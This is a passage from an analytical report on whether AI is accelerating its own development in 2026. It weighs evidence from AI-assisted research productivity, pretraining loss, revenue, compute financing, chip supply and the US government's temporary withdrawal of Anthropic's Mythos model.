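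Marina Favaro and Jack Clark later gave some of the missing details in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The company had asked 130 research staff about their output on projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extras like the website. Favaro and Clark still expect the true gain was somewhat below fourfold. In a separate survey of 18 employees, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

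### Code and research decisions at Anthropic

Company records don't depend on memory, but they can overstate productivity gains. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

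In the METR note *2026 07 08 anthropic researcher uplift*, Kwa (2026) explains how counting lines of code could mislead. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. People also ask AI for code they would not have bothered to write themselves, such as a complete rerun of a project's statistics as a single check. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because someone has to read all this code.

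Favaro and Clark also tested research judgement. They took 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. This second copy preferred the best Claude model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

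Favaro and Clark deliberately chose moments when the human had room to improve, so these percentages don't measure how often the models would beat researchers in general. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because every model was tested on the same moments, although the judge was also a Claude model.

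AI did better when the goal was clear. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week, while the agents closed 97%. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

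Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a more recent report from Anthropic that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. This is again a share of the work done, and doesn't show how much faster the company as a whole worked.

All of these measures are flawed, and most come from a company reporting on its own product. But their flaws differ, and all except the early 2025 trial indicate that AI speeds up research. The link from AI capability to research output is therefore very probably positive.

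### From faster researchers to faster research

Kwa assumes that Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and that AI speeds up only the coding. In the simplest economic model, eight times as much code then produces about 2.8 times as much research (the square root of eight).

Kwa finds that the estimate depends little on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time to other work. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding far more productive, about 23 times in one of Kwa's cases. The time this frees for other work brings the estimate back to nearly the same figure.

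Other adjustments matter more. If AI helps less with important code than with routine code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If the new code is also 1.8 times as wordy, it falls to about 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, but notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, so overall progress speeds up by less than the researchers do. Anthropic estimates that its staff's fourfold productivity gain made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the speed of progress would need a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of researcher productivity, that power must be about 0.19, because 40 to the power 0.19 is about 2. Kwa cites a much higher value of 0.55, suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who gives the remaining 0.45 to compute.

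| Gain in researcher productivity | Overall speed-up (power 0.19) | Overall speed-up (power 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 2.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 10 times | 1.5 times | 3.5 times |

The choice of exponent matters as much as the survey answers. With a fourfold gain, Anthropic's estimate of the exponent implies that research moves 30% faster, while Greenblatt's implies that it moves more than twice as fast.

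Greenblatt's formula also implies that faster progress at a company could easily be credited to better AI assistants when some or all of it came from more compute. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, and 3 to the power 0.45 is about 1.6. A year's growth in compute would therefore add about as much to research as a 2.5-fold gain in researcher productivity.

### OpenAI's spending on coding agents

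Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. It might have risen from 0.5% to 50% or from 0.005% to 0.5%, which would mean very different things. Cunningham and colleagues assume the share is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

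The increase is good evidence for the link, because a company wouldn't move scarce chips to coding agents unless it found them useful. It is weak evidence about the self-effect, because the figure measures an input, and more of that input would raise research output even if the AI models stayed the same. Part of any acceleration at OpenAI during those six months could therefore have come from running more AI rather than better AI.

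### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI has also published its figures for *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models learn to predict text in *pretraining*, the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

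A bend like this could come from a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, but it could also come from a backlog of human research and unused computing power. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, once OpenAI fixed the problem, it could apply two years of human research all at once and use computing power for which it had lacked a working method. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. gw isn't certain of this explanation, but thinks that any alternative should have to be more convincing.

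If a backlog explains the bend, the fall in loss should slow down again once the backlog runs out. A strong feedback loop would keep the loss falling at least as fast. A few months of data after the bend aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently, so raw computing power may not be the main cause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold, while better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the same holds for large models, some of the efficiency gain could come from companies spending more on data.

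It's also unclear whether capability accelerated along with the loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

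METR noticed a similar mismatch in December 2026. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend but two indices of capability do not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. A in the AI graph measures capability, so a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss doesn't necessarily mean a sevenfold change in A.

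### The bend in Anthropic's capability scores

Anthropic tracks its models with an index that combines scores from hundreds of tests. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the index rose between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company drew the line between the two periods.

Anthropic doesn't attribute the bend to AI. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said that AI had given them little help. The models they had were older and weaker than Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview couldn't have contributed to the bend. When staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major discovery by itself, a closer look usually showed that it had contributed less, sometimes by reliably carrying out a person's plan.

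The company has kept the details of the main advances secret, although it gave outside reviewers more information. Its conclusion also helped keep the model below a threshold in its own safety assessment, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of posts that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each began to improve about twice as fast, but at different times. OpenAI's speed-up came in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help researchers much, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. If AI assistants were driving the trend, we might expect the leading company to speed up twice, but each company sped up once. nostalgebraist suggests that both gained from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

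In *have ai capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI also links the 2024 speed-up to several changes that happened within a few months. Companies used more reinforcement learning, and their models used more compute on each answer. Three of Epoch AI's four measures accelerated. The fourth, from a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed steady progress.

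dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index and suggested that the data fit a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.6 times the earlier rate. Drawing a single line through such a jump would overstate the rise in A.

### Longer tasks and faster laboratories

A model's *time horizon*, as METR defines it, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In a November 2026 update on how well models do AI research tasks, METR reported that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

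Favaro and Clark give the earlier doubling time as seven months, so the pace has roughly doubled, from 1.7 to 3.3 doublings per year. Unless the doubling time keeps shrinking, this is acceleration only in the weakest of the three senses.

Compute could account for at least part of the change. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Companies were also shifting compute towards reinforcement learning, which trains models on the kind of task that METR tests. The time horizon doesn't separate these influences from the help AI gave researchers.

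The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to isolate that help. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, it forecast that advanced AI would arrive much sooner than it had previously expected, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. Kwa says the group divides the credit between labour and compute with a formula similar to the simple model above, so the estimate depends on the same uncertain powers as the table. The estimate also concerns the link, since it compares research with and without AI's help.

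### What the speed-up implies for the self-effect

A fixed speed-up can't sustain acceleration under diminishing returns. If AI made researchers four times as productive and then never became more helpful, progress would jump, but growth would later fall back towards its old rate. The self-effect depends on how much *more* helpful AI becomes with each advance.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how much each point of AI capability raises researchers' productivity. Anthropic's best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If researchers went from no gain to a fourfold gain over those 16 points, each point raised their productivity by about 9% (the sixteenth root of four is about 1.09). This is below the 15% per point needed for self-sustaining acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' growth model.

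The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes researchers rather than research as a whole. If overall progress only doubled, which is the upper limit of Anthropic's estimate, the gain per point would be about 4.4%. By this calculation, diminishing returns still outweighed the gain in the spring of 2026, and the self-effect was negative.

However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. Kwa reports that code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from AI haven't yet reached the threshold but are probably getting close to it. The workers in METR's survey described a slower rise, putting the increase in the value of their work at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and predicting 2.5 times for March 2027.

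The evidence therefore supports a plus sign for the link much more strongly than either sign for the self-effect. The best available calculation gives the self-effect a minus sign, but it depends on a self-reported gain, one index and a growth model, and AI companies have since released stronger models. Records of faster progress don't refute the calculation, because more compute, better data or a backlog of human ideas could have caused the same speedup.

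Better data would have to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more easily, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. They also propose a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises productivity. A company could, for example, give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same compute for each. Researchers may refuse to go without the better model, which is the same difficulty METR met in its second trial.

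## Evidence on revenue, finance and compute

If extra computing power caused part of the recent acceleration in AI, it matters where the money for chips comes from. In the AI graph, it comes from the investment loop, which runs from capability to revenue to compute spending and back to capability. Until autumn 2026, the leading developers published few figures for testing these links. Then Anthropic disclosed its accounts in order to sell shares, and reporters obtained figures for OpenAI.

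### Better models and revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But R in the graph, the growth rate of revenue, fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The quarterly increase in dollars also fell, from about $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year.

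Anthropic's sales kept rising in October. The company reported a *run rate*, or revenue over a short period extended to a full year, of $81 billion as of October 31 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Third-quarter revenue, annualized the same way, was $68 billion.

OpenAI ended November with a revenue run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before and about 20% below its target, according to a report relayed in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). According to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, OpenAI had expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year, after a third quarter in which revenue grew by nearly 50%.

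Both articles partly blame the flat revenue on the poor reception of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models. But the models came out on 17 November, about six weeks after revenue went flat, so their reception can't explain October's revenue. At most, it explains why a rise that OpenAI was counting on didn't come.

A company's revenue also depends on how its models compare with its competitors'. According to 虎嗅网, GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of spending by developers who build AI into their own software, while GPT-6 had taken 23.9% at the same stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and partly to a strong rival from OpenAI. R covers the whole industry, so it changes little when a customer switches supplier. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which puts their combined revenue at about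 $27 billion, almost 50% more than in the previous quarter.

This supports a plus sign for the link from capability to revenue but doesn't measure its strength, because Anthropic was also signing up new customers. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that 11,900 businesses now each bring it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Some of them would probably have signed up even if the models had stopped improving, because large organisations take time to adopt new technology.

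### When cheaper AI earns more, and when it earns less

Progress also lowers prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the fall was much faster than average. The cost of scoring 75% fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

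Suppose the price a company charges per task falls from 13 cents to one cent. Its revenue rises only if customers buy more than 13 times as many tasks.

| Extra usage for each 1% cut in price | Tasks per day | Revenue per day |
|---|---|---|
| before the cut | 1 million | $130,000 |
| 0.5% | 3.6 million | $36,000 |
| 1% | 13 million | $130,000 |
| 1.2% | 21.7 million | $217,000 |

Revenue differs sixfold between a customer response of 0.5% and one of 1.2%. So far the industry seems to match the last row of the table. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes usage as rising faster than costs are falling, so total spending keeps climbing.

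Anthropic's accounts provide a more direct check. The company told investors that price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, around 3% of the roughly $17.6 billion it would otherwise have taken in. Yet a 13-fold annual fall in the price of a fixed level of ability means that this price roughly halves every quarter.

The two figures probably differ so much because customers move on to newer models, which sell at higher prices, rather than keep buying the same level of ability. A developer that stopped improving its models would face the full fall in price as rivals caught up. Falling prices therefore make revenue depend more on continued progress, at least for a single company.

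The plus sign from A to R is thus a net effect, since better AI attracts more use but cheaper AI brings in less per task. Users also get much of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments on how much money people would accept to give up AI chatbots, and the implied value is well above what the companies earn.

### What companies spend on compute

Anthropic's compute spending rose 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its revenue rose 47%. Compute spending was $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and $9.9 billion in the third, according to a Chinese news report, 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. Revenue per dollar of compute spending rose from less than 70 cents in late 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.72 in the third.

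The third-quarter bill included $5 billion for short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. Part of the extra spending therefore went to higher prices instead of more chips. This fits the assumption that compute spending damps itself, since a company that wants a lot of chips quickly has to pay more for each one.

Over a longer period, the link from revenue to spending looks strong. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI reports that the company's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $40 billion a year. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year.

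At OpenAI, however, spending has run far ahead of revenue. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked OpenAI figures for 2025 of $13 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, almost half of which went to Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 figure. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it planned, and another $40 billion next year. So far, its spending plans have not stalled, even though its revenue has.

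The industry-wide sums are larger still. In April, Axios put this year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, though some of that pays for data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Such spending quadrupled between the release of GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Nvidia's revenue is a measure of compute spending, because it comes from other companies buying chips. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) that Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the third quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier. About 93% of this, $108 billion, came from data centres. Spending is growing fast, but K is a growth rate, and one year's figure isn't enough to tell whether that rate is rising.

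Nvidia's data centre sales were about four times the $27 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earned in a similar period. The comparison isn't exact, because many other companies buy chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-funded developers, including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But current sales of AI models clearly didn't pay for all these chips. Cloud companies also funded them from their older businesses, as did investors and lenders who expect much larger sales later.

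### Expected revenue as a variable

Cunningham and colleagues note that developers get most of their budgets from investors, who expect future revenue, rather than from current revenue. The AI graph has no variable for these expectations, so we add X, the growth rate of the future AI revenue that investors and lenders expect. Three new arrows, all with plus signs, connect X to the graph. Faster progress raises expectations (A to X), as does faster revenue growth (R to X), and higher expectations bring more money for chips (X to K). We also assume that optimism fades unless new results renew it, so X damps itself.

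The graph now has three reinforcing loops through compute spending: the original one through revenue, one through expectations alone, and a longer one in which revenue raises expectations. To show how much difference this can make, the example below assumes that every variable damps itself at strength one and leaves out restriction. All three loops pass through A, so their strengths add up. The numbers are only illustrative.

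| Loop | No expectations | With expectations | Investors react half again as strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → R → K → A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A → X → K → A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A → R → X → K → A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Effect of a lasting push on A | 1.25 times | 5 times | no stable path |

The bottom row uses Mason's formula, 1/(1 − total). Actual revenue responds to progress in the same way in every column, and only investors' behaviour differs. An investment loop that is weak when companies spend what they earn can become strong, or even run away, when they spend what others expect them to earn.

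The predicted directions hardly change. With restriction back in the graph, 24 of the 25 entries in the response table have definite signs if the system is stable and capability growth damps itself. The exception is still restriction's response to a push on itself. The new variable does add a new kind of push, a lasting wave of optimism, which would raise capability, revenue, spending and restriction even if nothing about the technology had changed.

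### Loans that suppliers guarantee

The best evidence for the arrow from expectations to spending comes from Anthropic's data centres. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the project. Lenders agreed to much of it early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so existing sales can't explain their decision.

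About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's AI chips, in four steps:

1. Investors lend money to a company that exists only for this deal.
2. The company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, covers much of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt.

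Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports but demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it doesn't. The gap of 2.75 percentage points overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the supported lenders also get repaid first. Even so, investors were willing to lend billions of dollars with little more than Anthropic's future payments and the chips as security.

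Five more projects borrowed $15.2 billion to construct the buildings. Fluidstack, which runs data centres, will rent them on Anthropic's behalf, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

These arrangements can also make demand look stronger than it is. Forlini points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors as well as its suppliers of computing power. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on renting that company's chips. The cloud company then reports $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid for AI.

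Supplier support also creates a two-link reinforcing loop, in which chip sales strengthen suppliers' finances and stronger suppliers can guarantee more loans for chips. The Quirk–Ruppert condition doesn't allow such loops, so the signs alone can't guarantee stability. The loop also works in reverse, because if a large developer failed to pay, its suppliers would have to cover the losses while losing a customer, and could guarantee fewer new loans.

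Contracts also slow any cut in spending. By early November, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, of which about $452 billion falls due by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, compared with a revenue run rate of $81 billion. Tully reports that the company can't cancel 70% of its main compute contracts by value. Its customers have made no similar commitment, and *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors: "Our revenue is primarily consumption-based".

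A rise in revenue can therefore lead to new orders within months, while a fall might barely change spending until cash or credit runs short. The arrow from R to K has the same sign in both cases, but its strength may differ.

### A fall in shares and a record offering

On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. calculated in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*.

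In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, Reuters listed three worries among investors: whether companies could finance their plans, whether AI spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. These worries concern three different parts of the graph: the supply of money for compute, the link from capability to revenue, and restriction. We can't tell from a single fall in share prices which of them changed. Share prices also respond to interest rates and investors' willingness to take risks, which aren't in the graph.

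It is also too early to tell from the fall whether lower expectations reduce compute spending. Nvidia announced its doubled revenue twelve days after the shares fell on 5 November, but that quarter had ended before the fall, and customers had ordered the chips even earlier. If the arrow from X to K is strong, a lasting fall in expectations should reduce new orders and the cloud companies' spending plans for 2027, though a brief fall might have no detectable effect.

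Two weeks after the sell-off, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day. That valuation was about 22 times its October run rate, so buyers were paying mainly for expected future revenue.

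The offering shows that at least one developer could still raise a very large sum soon after a sharp fall in the market, but not that the money bought additional compute. Anthropic already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so a shortage of chips may hold it back more than a shortage of money. The reported total can also overstate what a company receives. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company would receive none of the proceeds from shares sold by existing holders.

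OpenAI had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November, according to 虎嗅网, and it cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. Investors gave far more to Anthropic, whose sales were still growing, which suggests that they pay attention to revenue, as the arrow from R to X assumes. But two companies are a small sample, and they also differ in their costs, products and customers. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, while Anthropic's was $567 million.

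Share prices also moved on 4 December, when news of OpenAI's flat revenue came out. Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%. The weak revenue may have lowered expectations, but the falls may also reflect a difficult Senate hearing that Nvidia's chief executive had faced the day before. Anthropic's shares barely moved. They had dropped below the offer price within a week of the sale but by 4 December stood 45% above it. The response table covers only lasting changes in expectations, and prices this changeable are a poor guide to those.

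### From money to working chips

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because hardware improved. Cunningham and colleagues report that capability scores have risen by roughly the same amount each time training compute was multiplied by a given factor, over many orders of magnitude. This is good evidence for the plus sign from K to A, although researchers were also improving their methods during this period.

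Recent estimates of how fast AI computing capacity is growing vary with what they measure. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity, measured in calculations per second, grew 2.6-fold. The gap arose because newer chips are better suited to running agents.

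Companies can't always get chips quickly, even when they have the money. According to the International Energy Agency's latest *World Energy Outlook*, as summarised in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026), data centres wait a long time for grid connections, and power equipment, memory and packaging (the manufacturing step that joins processors and memory into a finished chip) are scarce. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and companies won't build all of them. Epoch AI likewise found that packaging and memory, rather than the processors themselves, limited the output of AI chips in 2025.

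The agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would multiply computing capacity almost a hundredfold over the same five years. If the projection is right, either that growth will slow or each unit of electricity will have to support far more computing.

When chip supply can't keep up, extra spending raises prices. If companies double their chip budgets in a year when suppliers can deliver only 30% more chips, the average price rises by 54%, and most of the new money buys no additional computing power. A single developer can still get ahead by outbidding others, which is easier when the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. The arrow from K to A may therefore be strong for one company but much weaker for the industry.

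Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for a lag between when Nvidia records a sale and when OpenAI can use the chips. The chips sold in Nvidia's $108 billion quarter will contribute to better models only after buyers have installed them and researchers have completed new training runs. Comparing this quarter's spending with this quarter's progress therefore wouldn't show the effect of that spending, because the progress resulted from earlier spending.

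### Research and customers compete for chips

A chip can't run an experiment and process a customer's query at the same time. The AI graph doesn't show this conflict because it has only one variable for compute spending.

Suppose a developer uses 60,000 chips for research and 40,000 to serve customers. If each chip serving customers earns $50,000 a year, annual revenue is $2 billion. If demand is high enough to keep every chip busy and the company moves 10,000 chips from customers to research, revenue drops to $1.5 billion. Revenue can return to $2 billion only if the research eventually produces a model that lets each of the 30,000 chips still serving customers earn a third more.

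Using compute for research has a direct negative effect on revenue and a later, indirect positive effect through better models. Moving chips from customers to research once lowers the *level* of revenue, so R, which is a growth rate, dips briefly and then recovers. To keep R down, the company would have to keep taking chips from customers, which it can't do forever.

Developers have given research a large share of their compute. OpenAI devoted about 90% of its 2024 research compute to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model, and the rest to final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. More recent figures from Epoch AI, based on company documents and press reports, show how developers divide compute between research and customers. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* lists the amounts for three developers, two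 of them Chinese.

| Company | Research compute | Compute for customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | $0.14 billion | $0.04 billion | 78% |
| Z.ai | $0.18 billion | $0.01 billion | 95% |

The Anthropic figures cover 2025 and rest partly on the company's own projections. Its revenue has grown so much since then that it may now use a larger share of its chips to serve customers.

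Anthropic has ways to ease the conflict. A source told Axios that the company schedules training around the hours when customers are most active, so some research uses chips that would otherwise be mostly idle. Anthropic can also rent more chips at short notice, as it did in the third quarter, and accept lower profits. The negative effect on revenue is therefore largest when customers are busy and chips are hard to rent.

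Anthropic is giving up revenue now for the reason shown in the graph. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as a plan to "close the loop", that is, to use AI to improve AI, and as a warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. On this view, a developer that used all its chips to serve customers would earn more this year but have a worse product to sell next year.

AI agents have increased the amount of compute that research needs. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Luke Emberson values OpenAI researchers' use of agents at the prices outside customers pay. This gives a rough upper limit on the revenue OpenAI forgoes, since the loss would be that large only if the chips could have served paying customers instead. If use doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, far more than the number of chips could. Either the growth slows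 soon, or the agents will use chips that would otherwise serve customers or run the experiments the agents are meant to help with.

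## Evidence on what drives regulation and what it does

Even a developer with plenty of money and chips needs permission to train, sell and power its models. The AI graph represents this limit with the regulation loop, in which faster progress raises restriction (A to G) and restriction slows progress (G to A). In 2026, the US government forced two of the world's strongest AI models off the market and allowed them back 19 days later, which provided evidence on both links.

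The feedback loop between AI progress and regulation makes this evidence hard to interpret. If fast progress causes strict rules, the two will tend to appear together, and someone comparing periods might conclude that rules don't slow AI or even speed it up. To learn what rules do, we need cases where they changed for some reason other than the pace of AI. We also need to know whether anything besides AI changed at the same time before we can say what caused the rules.

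### The American controls of 2026

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* begins its account in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump had promised fewer rules for AI and had repealed his predecessor's AI order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed an order on testing powerful models in late May, and that Trump signed a nearly identical one on 2 June.

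The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. Under one clause, nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing.

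Ten days later, in a letter dated 12 June, the Commerce Department required one company, Anthropic, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or to Fable, a version of the same model with more safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Because the requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, the company switched off both models for every customer.

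The government soon backed down. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June, and that both models were back by 1 July. In return, Anthropic promised to let federal officials test future models before release. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

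### Capability or politics?

An administration that disliked regulation began to control AI models within three months of a leap in their abilities. This looks like good evidence that AI progress increases restriction, though politics could also explain much of what happened. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the June decision followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds, and that it may have been an attempt to crush a disliked company. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to.

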